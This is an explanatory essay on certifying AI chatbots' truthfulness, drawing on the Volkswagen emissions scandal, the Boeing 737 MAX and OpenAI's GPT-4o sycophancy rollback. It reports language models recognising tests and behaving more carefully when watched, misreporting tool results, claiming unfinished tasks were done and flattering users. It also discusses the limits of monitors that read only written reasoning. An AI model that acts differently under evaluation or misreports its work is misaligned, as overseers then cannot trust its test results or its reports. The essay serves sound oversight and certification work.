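American rules limited diesel cars to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Regulators checked this in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds while the car's wheels turned on rollers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, used portable equipment to measure three diesel cars' emissions on real roads. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit on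 rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested them again in 2015 and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and about 11 million worldwide.

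People outside the official scheme discovered the gap by using the ordinary product in ordinary conditions. The company explained the gap away for more than a year and stopped only when the regulators withheld something it needed.

Other manufacturers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the ICCT reviewed road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars and found average emissions about seven times the European limit. Some manufacturers reduced their emission controls in cold weather, outside the narrow temperature range of the laboratory test, and argued that this protected the engine. A product can therefore perform much worse in use than in testing, even without software that detects a test, if engineers tune it to a test much narrower than real use.

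Europe responded by adding a road test, in which a car carries measuring equipment through town, country and motorway traffic. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. Diesels could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre on the road, and new models could emit 1.43 times the limit from 2020. Roadside measurements have since generally found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from older ones approved to the same laboratory limit. The size of the fall varies between studies, and some of it may be due to closer scrutiny after the scandal. The road test also covers only certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures, and a car may still pollute more outside them.

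### How well models recognise tests

A language model can also behave differently in a test if it notices signs that distinguish the test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks them correctly scores 1.

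The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families. The exact ranking is less certain because the method affects the scores. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model also tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other systems.

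Typical test questions are much easier to spot than these scores suggest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, but 98.9 to 100 per cent of the material from each group of standard tests. These included public and private question sets, so keeping questions secret did not make them look real. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style wording.

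Models that anyone can download seem to be worse at telling when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.82 for people in an earlier study. When the researchers used material where an exam-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.62, so many models were responding to the format and not the purpose. This distinction matters little to a certifier, because a chatbot that is more careful with anything that looks like an exam will get a flattering result either way.

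### Whether recognition changes the answers

Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then answers differently, and there is evidence that this sometimes happens in safety tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. OpenAI has said that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

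Nayan and colleagues tested the effect directly by putting 200 harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real, so models were at least as careful when reminded of real consequences as when reminded of a test. The effects varied greatly between models, and only 21 of 140 comparisons for individual models were statistically significant. The study's measures of evaluation awareness were mostly unrelated to each other, so a certifier can't use a chatbot's ability to spot tests to predict how much its answers will change.

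The evidence on truthfulness is much thinner. The closest study is *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, in which Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models. In every model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best part of the network. They then collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had another AI model check them for signs that the answering model thought it was being tested. For every model, the checker found no such signs in at least 93.9 per cent of the answers. These measurements leave open whether recognising a test made the answers any more honest.

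Williams and colleagues add some reassurance about question-and-answer tests. They used an AI monitor to look for reasoning about oversight in GPT-5.2's written thoughts and to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it affected the model's decisions. The average was 0.25 on a mathematics competition, 0.53 on a private set of questions, and 50.5 on tests designed to tempt a model into scheming. So GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every factual test but seldom appeared to act on it. This evidence is weak in one respect, because a monitor can read only what the model writes down. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between the internal signal on a question and what the model wrote about being tested.

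There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on facts than on safety. A model that doesn't know the current benefit rate can't learn it by noticing an exam. It could, however, search the benefit rules more thoroughly, decline more often when unsure, or be less willing to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives false answers to 0.5 per cent of questions that look like a test and 2 per cent of the others. If *r* is the share of questions that look like a test, the overall falsehood rate in per cent is

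0.5*r* + 2(1 − *r*).

GPT-5.2's figures suggest that *r* is about 99 per cent in an ordinary exam and about 5 per cent among claimants. The certifier would then measure a falsehood rate of 0.52 per cent in the exam, while the rate among claimants would be 1.93 per cent. Adding exam questions would make the certifier more confident in the 0.52 per cent figure without bringing it closer to the rate among claimants.

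Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests in training without anybody intending it. Heidari and colleagues examined two open models at successive stages of training. Both could already distinguish tests from real conversations to some extent before their developers trained them as assistants, and they became better at it when that training began. Li and colleagues cite the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

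A certifier therefore can't rely on penalties alone, because a developer can't be deterred from something it doesn't know about. Even a developer's sincere assurance that it has built no such feature is weak evidence. There may be no line of code for an inspector to find, so the certifier has to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour outside them, as the researchers in West Virginia did. If it can't, it may have to withhold judgement. Heidari and colleagues mention a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested that the results would be unreliable.

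### Replaying real conversations before release

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI now does this before releasing some models, with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations with it, so anyone with the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

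Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

Several of the 20 categories concern honesty. The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4, the rates after its release, and the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, all per 100,000 replies.

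| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool, such as a search | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49 | 15 | 35 |

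The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it forecast that invented facts would halve, and they became more common. Assuming no change would have given a closer forecast for all five behaviours except the misreporting of tools. The results also did not support a preregistered prediction that the simulation would beat that assumption over all 20 categories. The simulation did better on large changes. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts.

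According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI considers the method unable to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Much of the error seems to come from imperfect copies of the model's working environment, such as its search tools. A benefits chatbot would have this problem too. If the certifier replays a July question in September, the benefit rules may have changed, so the grader has to mark the answer by September's rules.

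A bigger drawback for a certifier is that the honesty categories don't measure how often the model's replies are false. The grader identifies invented facts by looking for conflicts between the model's reasoning and its reply, so a sincere mistake about a benefit deadline doesn't count. To measure truthfulness, the certifier would have to check the replies against the law.

An outside certifier also lacks the developer's conversations with its users. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. They identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is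 useful for a rough comparison but too weak to support a figure on a certificate. All these results come from OpenAI staff testing OpenAI's models, and the researchers are unsure whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models.

### Comparing the test with ordinary use

The certifier of a benefits chatbot could get suitable conversations from the council, which has records of what claimants asked its older chatbot or telephone helpline. These contain details of people's health, income and families. Removing names is fairly easy, but someone's age, savings and number of children often determine the right answer, so they have to stay in. The council would need claimants' consent or another legal basis to share the records. The records also cover only past questions, and people will ask different ones if a certificate makes them trust the chatbot with bigger decisions.

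Real questions don't come with reference answers either. If checking one reply against the law takes 20 minutes, checking 5,000 takes about 1,670 hours, or ten months of one person's work. Evans and colleagues propose checking each statement quickly and investigating fully only when the result is uncertain. If an automatic check referred a tenth of the replies to a person, the work would shrink to about a month. The certifier would also need to check some of the replies that passed, to find out how many errors the automatic check misses.

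Anonymous testers can also use the chatbot through ordinary accounts. This works only after release, and the testers have to behave just like real users. Evans and colleagues think this is feasible for structured tasks such as customer service but difficult for general conversation. At five minutes each, 5,000 conversations would take about 420 hours. Automated testers would be much cheaper, but a system might be truthful with them and untruthful with people.

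By using both real questions and anonymous testers, the certifier can find out where a gap between tested and untested behaviour comes from. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, did something similar in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It summarised tasks from its staff's work with a coding assistant and ran them in its test set-up to see whether the task or the set-up revealed that it was a test. Many of the dangers the institute studies arise only in unusual, high-stakes situations, which may look like tests however well it builds them. A truthfulness certifier has an easier job because the questions it needs are ordinary ones.

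The table shows invented results for the benefits chatbot, with 5,000 questions in each row.

| Questions and how they reach the chatbot | False answers |
|---|---|
| Exam questions through the certifier's test account | 0.5% |
| The same questions through ordinary accounts | 0.6% |
| The same questions reworded as claimants would ask them, through ordinary accounts | 1.0% |
| Real claimants' questions, with the replies checked by hand | 2.0% |

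The difference between the first two rows is well within chance, so nothing suggests that the company gave the certifier a special version. Rewording the questions adds 0.4 percentage points, which is about 2.2 standard errors and probably real. The chatbot may take more care with exam wording, or claimants' wording may be vaguer and harder to answer. To help decide, the certifier could give both versions to experienced benefits advisers. If they do equally well on both, vagueness is a less likely explanation. The last step, from 1 to 2 per cent, suggests instead that claimants ask about things the exam covered too thinly, so the certifier should change its mix of questions.

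Small samples can easily miss such differences. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent in the test and 1 per cent in use, 5,000 questions of each kind give a gap of about 2.9 standard errors. With only 500 questions from ordinary use, the gap would be about 1.1 standard errors, and the certifier could easily mistake it for chance. This matters for the budget because the row for ordinary use, which is the one claimants care about, is also the most expensive to fill.

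A certifier could follow Europe's car regulators and set two limits, such as 1 per cent in the test and 1.5 per cent in ordinary use. The chatbot in the table would pass the first and fail the second. If a product has no users yet, the certifier could issue a provisional certificate that gives only the test result, and add the result from ordinary use once enough claimants have used the chatbot.

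## Deciding when a certificate stops being valid

Suppose the benefits chatbot passes both in the exam and in ordinary use. Its certificate is accurate when issued, but it can become misleading later even if nobody cheats. The company may update the language model or change other parts of the system, such as its instructions or search tool. Claimants may start to rely on the chatbot for more serious decisions. Other AI systems may also improve so much that a chatbot with the same score now seems careless by comparison.

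An expiry date limits how long these problems can last, but it doesn't depend on when they start. A certifier can therefore also attach validity conditions, which are stated assumptions, such as that the model version has not changed. The certificate ends or pauses when one of these assumptions no longer holds.

### An update that passed its checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main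 reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

Before release, the new version generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the model. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the people who had tried the model by hand.

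VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from the weekend's early reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The faulty version lasted less than a week, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

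A certificate issued to "GPT-4o" at the start of April would no longer have described the model in use under that name after OpenAI updated it later that month. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a certifier would have learned of it from press coverage. A factual test might not have revealed the model's sycophancy, because sycophancy shows mostly when the user has already taken a position. A sycophantic benefits chatbot might correctly state the savings limit when asked, yet agree with a claimant who writes that she is sure her savings don't count. After any update, the certifier should therefore include some questions that contain a false assumption.

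The repair also shows how much a chatbot's truthfulness depends on things outside the model. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix edited only the model's instructions. If an edit can remove much of a fault within hours, another edit can introduce one just as quickly. Similarly, a company that saves money by letting its chatbot search fewer official pages will probably get more false answers from the same model.

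OpenAI adds that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Such shifts raise the stakes and can also raise the falsehood rate. Suppose 1 per cent of the certifier's questions concerned appeals, and the benefits chatbot gave false answers to 5 per cent of those and 0.45 per cent of the rest, for an overall rate of 0.5 per cent. If claimants hear that the chatbot is certified and appeals grow to 20 per cent of their questions, the rate rises to about 1.4 per cent, although the company has changed nothing.

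### When the pass mark falls behind the field

A chatbot that doesn't change can also become negligent under the standard of Evans and colleagues. That standard depends on what AI systems of the day can recognise as false, so more falsehoods count as negligent as those systems improve.

In one method Evans and colleagues suggest, evaluators give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and a group of benchmark AI systems scores it too. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the chatbot misstates how a claimant's pension affects her benefit. The evaluators, who have looked up the law, give the statement 0.05. The rule is confusing, and the benchmark systems of 2026 give the statement 0.4, so the error isn't negligent. A year later, better benchmark systems give it 0.1, so the same error now counts as negligent. Evans and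 colleagues also mention raising the threshold, which gives the certifier more precise control.

The comparison systems of March 2026 might have caught 10 of the benefits chatbot's 25 false answers, and those of March 2027 might catch 22. If the certifier allows 15 negligent falsehoods, the unchanged chatbot passes in 2026 and fails in 2027. Its plain falsehood rate is still 0.5 per cent, so a certificate that gives only that rate remains true, but a buyer can no longer assume the rate is good.

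A rising standard may force developers to improve a product that works as well as it ever did. Evans and colleagues would start leniently, while AI falsehoods are easy to spot, and raise the standard only as fast as developers can meet it without abandoning useful products. They would make an exception where falsehoods do so much harm that a minimum standard should apply regardless of what AI systems can achieve. A certifier needs such a minimum for statements about deadlines and payment amounts.

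It would be fair to judge each statement by the standard in force when it was made and apply the new pass mark only at renewal. The company then knows how long its result will stand, and the certifier has a reason to keep that period short.

### When the system knows more than the certifier

As AI systems become more capable, they can also make claims that certifiers are unable to check, a problem that no pass mark can solve. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand every important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. But a medical system might claim that two drugs interact badly, based on a pattern that no doctor on the certifier's panel can follow. If the certifier marks the claim as false, the developer will train the system to withhold such insights. If the certifier accepts claims it can't check, the system can make any claim on such subjects.

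In 2021 they did not consider this a current problem, because a group of human experts with enough time could outperform AI on almost all questions. That assumption is less safe now. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Experts have also made errors in answer keys, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed.

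Evans and colleagues think it very unclear whether a system trained to be truthful where people can check it will also be truthful where they can't. They suggest that certifiers might instead verify that a developer used a training method known to produce truthful systems, or use trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. Neither approach is ready for use, because there is no agreed training method that guarantees truthfulness, and certifiers would first need a way to establish that the trusted systems deserve trust. They write that it would be cause for extreme concern if stronger systems arrived before such methods did.

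A certifier can at least tell when it is approaching this limit. Whenever the chatbot's answer differs from the answer key, a panel could investigate the question without knowing which answer is the chatbot's. If the panel sides with the chatbot in 24 of 40 such disputes about one subject, the key is less reliable than the chatbot where they disagree, and the certifier should stop certifying that subject until it has better experts or tools. Benefits law will probably reach this point late, because its rules are written down and a patient adviser can look them up.

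### Four-year certificates and ten-week updates

Existing certificates last for years. The EU's AI Act caps certificates at five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and at four years for other high-risk uses, such as identifying people by their faces. Providers can extend a certificate after a reassessment. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, normally run for three years, with a check at least once a year. This schedule is reasonable for an organisation's working methods, which change slowly, but those certificates do not assess a particular chatbot's answers.

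Models change much faster. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. Model abilities are also growing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks that leading models can complete, by METR's measure, was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The table applies a four-month doubling to each period.

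| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Between major GPT-4o updates | about 10 weeks | 1.5 times |
| Between checks on a management-system certificate | 1 year | 8 times |
| Full term of a management-system certificate | 3 years | 512 times |
| Longest term under the AI Act, other high-risk uses | 4 years | 4,096 times |
| Longest term under the AI Act, AI in regulated products | 5 years | 32,768 times |

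The lower rows aren't forecasts, because nobody knows whether the trend will last long enough for task lengths to grow 512 times, from 16 hours to about four working years. But even at a quarter of the present growth rate, task lengths would grow eightfold during a four-year certificate.

Task length also measures capability rather than truthfulness, so a model can become much better at long programming jobs without making fewer false statements about pensions. But a newer model may well be more truthful, as the rise in AA-Omniscience scores suggests, so a long wait for a new certificate can do harm. Suppose the certified chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, while its successor would get 0.25 per cent wrong. If recertification delays the successor by three months, claimants get 75 extra false answers.

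The pace also affects the comparison systems a certifier needs for judging negligence. The certifier might be tempted to rely on published research to learn what current systems can recognise. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models on practical tasks, mostly using an AI model to extract the details. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the paper's tests. The comparison used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests and gives GPT-5 a value of 150.

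The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from a more powerful tier released nine months later, is 7.9 points. Most papers don't give test dates, so the 10.45 figure depends on the audit's assumption that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave medians between 3.83 and 14.84 points. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median was 3.52. The papers' gap has been growing by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common model in these papers was still GPT-4o.

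*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the delay in time instead, across 5,775 medical papers. By the second quarter of 2026, papers were published an average of about six quarters after the release of the newest model family they named. The delay would have reached nearly 11 quarters if researchers had kept using their 2023 mix of models, so they are switching to newer ones, but not fast enough to keep up.

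Gringras and Salahshoor caution that results from models behind the frontier may still hold for newer ones. But a certifier that bases its negligence standard on this literature risks excusing errors that current systems avoid. It needs to run the comparison systems itself, at about the same time as it tests the chatbot.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certifiers will often want to carry an approval over to an updated product, because testing everything again is slow and expensive. Aviation regulators do this routinely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to that certificate. FAA rules let a manufacturer concentrate on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected.

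The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the early design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, allowed it to move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, and let a single sensor trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

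The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the certification documents. Separate groups at the FAA had received information about it in pieces, which made its importance hard to recognise. The panel recommended that regulators assess how changes affect the whole aircraft. Indonesia's accident investigators also criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and faults in the airline's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency.

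In September 2020 the transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing that the software now worked at low speed. Boeing had a strong reason to present the aircraft as familiar, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

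The approval also stayed in force despite strong evidence against it. After the Indonesian crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA sent airlines instructions for pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

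An updated chatbot is far less dangerous, but a certifier could repeat several of these mistakes. A supplier might describe a new tool as a small addition and later expand what it does, while the certifier still relies on its assessment of the early design. OpenAI's engineers tested their changes to GPT-4o one at a time and judged each one good, but problems appeared when they combined them. A certifier should therefore test the finished version that claimants will use, however small the company says the changes are.

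### Expiry dates, retests and approved changes

A fixed expiry date is the simplest rule to run and the hardest to dispute. It works even when nobody has noticed a change to the chatbot, provided the badge disappears when the date passes. TRUSTe's missed rechecks show what can happen if it doesn't. The certifier could host the badge on its own website so that it disappears from the chatbot's page automatically. However, if the chatbot's model changes every ten weeks, a one-year certificate describes the current version for less than a fifth of the year.

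Retesting after every update closes that gap but takes a lot of work. Suppose the certifier asks 1,000 fresh questions after each update and suspends the certificate if 11 or more answers are false. If the falsehood rate is still 0.5 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 per cent. The test detects a rise to 2 per cent about 99 per cent of the time, but a rise to 1 per cent only about 42 per cent of the time. At five updates a year and half an hour per question, writing the questions for one chatbot would take 2,500 hours a year.

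Small increases in the falsehood rate can also add up. If each update raises the rate by a quarter, five updates take it from 0.5 to about 1.5 per cent. A test that compares each version only with the one before would probably miss every step, so the certifier should compare each version with the rate printed on the certificate.

Approving some changes in advance reduces the work of reassessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices that use AI to submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply for approval. Under its final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps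 its intended use. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, systems that keep learning after release don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one. A system does need a new assessment if an unplanned change affects whether it meets the Act's requirements, or if its intended purpose changes.

For the benefits chatbot, an approved plan could cover the new payment rates each April. The company would update the documents, ask the chatbot 200 questions about amounts, and restore the old version if more than one answer was wrong. It could not use the plan to swap the language model or add housing law. Such plans suit routine corrections, which claimants need quickly. They help much less with changes whose effects are hard to foresee, such as GPT-4o's training changes. They also cover only what the company does. If claimants begin to use the same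 chatbot for more serious decisions, neither the FDA's plans nor the AI Act's rule on changes would by itself require a new test, because the software has not changed.

Brundage and colleagues propose validity conditions to cover more of these cases. Each audit finding would list the assumptions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and the kinds of change that would require a new assessment. If a key assumption failed, the finding would automatically stop being valid, without waiting for an expiry date. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company is run, once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated checks would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as settings and user behaviour.

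Their comparisons come from information security, where certified organisations have to maintain their safeguards, and from aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment when it no longer meets the terms of its approval. They acknowledge that AI systems change more often than products in other regulated industries, sometimes gradually, and that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger recertification. If the threshold is too low, the badge will be withdrawn and restored so often that users ignore it. If the company decides which changes are important, it will be tempted to call most of them minor. A workable compromise is to require the short test after any change outside an approved plan, and the full test only after a failed short test, for a new subject or at the expiry date.

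### Conditions for the benefits chatbot

The table gives sample conditions for a truthfulness certificate. The figures are illustrative, and a certifier would have to adjust them to the product.

| The certificate assumes that | If this fails |
|---|---|
| The company runs the language model that the certifier tested | The certifier suspends the certificate until the new version passes the short test |
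| The instructions, filters, search tool and other tools are unchanged, apart from changes in the approved plan | The same short test applies |
| The company enters new payment rates and rules within five working days of a change in the law | The chatbot warns users about the affected subject, and after ten days the certifier suspends the certificate |
| The company offers the chatbot only for questions about benefits | The certificate ends if the company advertises it for anything else |
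| No more than 5 per cent of claimants' questions concern appeals | The certifier tests 1,000 questions about appeals within a month |
| No more than 1.5 per cent of answers in ordinary use are false | The certifier suspends the certificate and investigates |
| The answer key is right in most disputes that the expert panel settles | The certificate stops covering that subject |
| Twelve months have not passed since the full test | The certificate ends, and the chatbot must meet the current pass mark to renew it |

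The company should give two weeks' notice of planned changes, with an exception for urgent repairs. If these conditions were applied strictly, OpenAI would have lost its certificate for the Sunday-night fix that improved GPT-4o. A company could therefore return to the last certified version at any time without a test. It could also make an emergency repair immediately if it tells the certifier the same day and submits the repaired version for testing within a week. Until that version passes, the chatbot's page should show that the certificate is suspended and give the reason.

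## Monitoring certified systems and withdrawing certificates

Most of these conditions protect claimants only if somebody notices when one fails. A company may announce a new model, but nobody will announce that the share of false answers has doubled, so the certifier has to keep sampling answers from real use, checking them and comparing the falsehood rate with the one on the certificate. If the rate looks too high, the certifier investigates, and may then warn the company or suspend or withdraw the certificate.

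Searching the first few hundred conversations after release, as Evans and colleagues suggest, is a good way to catch large failures, such as a filter that somebody forgot to switch on. If a chatbot certified as answering 2 per cent of questions falsely actually did so for 10 per cent, 300 conversations with one question each would contain about 30 falsehoods instead of 6. But 300 conversations will usually miss a falsehood that turns up once in 1,000, and later updates can add new ones, so the sampling has to continue for as long as the certificate lasts.

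### Who reads the conversations

The company holds the conversations, but it shouldn't choose which ones the certifier reads. It can number them all and let the certifier pick numbers at random once the week is over. It then removes names, addresses and reference numbers from the selected conversations and hands over only those. The certifier's staff can read them on a computer that doesn't allow copying, and delete them after, say, 90 days unless somebody disputes a mark.

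Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for companies' secrets. A few members of the audit team would visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement, and an AI system would summarise whatever is too sensitive to share. The public would get a shortened report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. A summary can't replace a benefits conversation, because the checker needs the exact words of the answer. But software could cut the parts of a claimant's story that are irrelevant to the answer.

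If the company shares only the conversations of people who consent, the sample may be unrepresentative. Someone appealing against a benefit decision may be less willing to share her case than someone asking about opening hours. The certifier can ask how many conversations there were on each subject, since these counts identify nobody. If appeals make up 10 per cent of all conversations but 4 per cent of the shared ones, the certifier can give the shared appeals more weight.

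A dishonest company could also delete bad conversations before the certifier draws its sample. Evans and colleagues propose sending outside testers to probe deployed systems, and these testers can help catch such deletions because they keep their own copies. Suppose they have collected ten false answers over several months. If the company had been deleting half of all conversations with false answers, the chance of finding all ten in its records would be about 1 in 1,000. Asking the company for those conversations reveals which accounts belong to testers, so the certifier then has to retire those accounts.

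### How quickly sampling detects a change

Suppose a council's housing chatbot is certified as having a falsehood rate of 2 per cent in ordinary use, and the certifier checks 200 answers a week. The certifier should find about four falsehoods a week, though two or six would be normal. If an update raises the rate to 4 per cent, it should find about eight. The certifier needs to decide in advance how many falsehoods will trigger an alarm.

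Under the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, a count that averages four a week reaches nine in about 2.1 per cent of weeks. An alarm set at nine therefore sounds falsely about once in 47 weeks (an exact calculation gives 50). After the update, the average is eight and the chance of reaching nine is about 41 per cent, so the alarm takes about two and a half weeks (1/0.41) on average to catch the change.

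The table shows the benefit of checking more answers. It assumes that the chatbot gives 2,300 answers a week and that a person needs 20 minutes to check each one. At that volume, the update adds 46 false answers a week.

| Answers checked per week | Alarm at | False alarm about once in | Average time to catch a rise to 4% | Extra false answers by then | Hours of checking per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
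| 100 | 6 | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 210 | 33 |
| 200 | 9 | 47 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 110 | 67 |
| 400 | 15 | 58 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 70 | 133 |
| 800 | 25 | 45 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 50 | 267 |

Checking 200 answers a week instead of 100 spares tenants about 100 false answers after a bad update, while going from 400 to 800 spares them about 20 more for four times as much extra work. A better use of the money is to check 100 answers in an ordinary week and 1,000 in the week after each announced update. With five updates a year, this costs about the same as checking 200 every week and would catch a doubling in the rate of false answers within the week about 96 per cent of the time. If the company doesn't announce an update, however, the certifier would still take nearly five weeks to catch the doubling.

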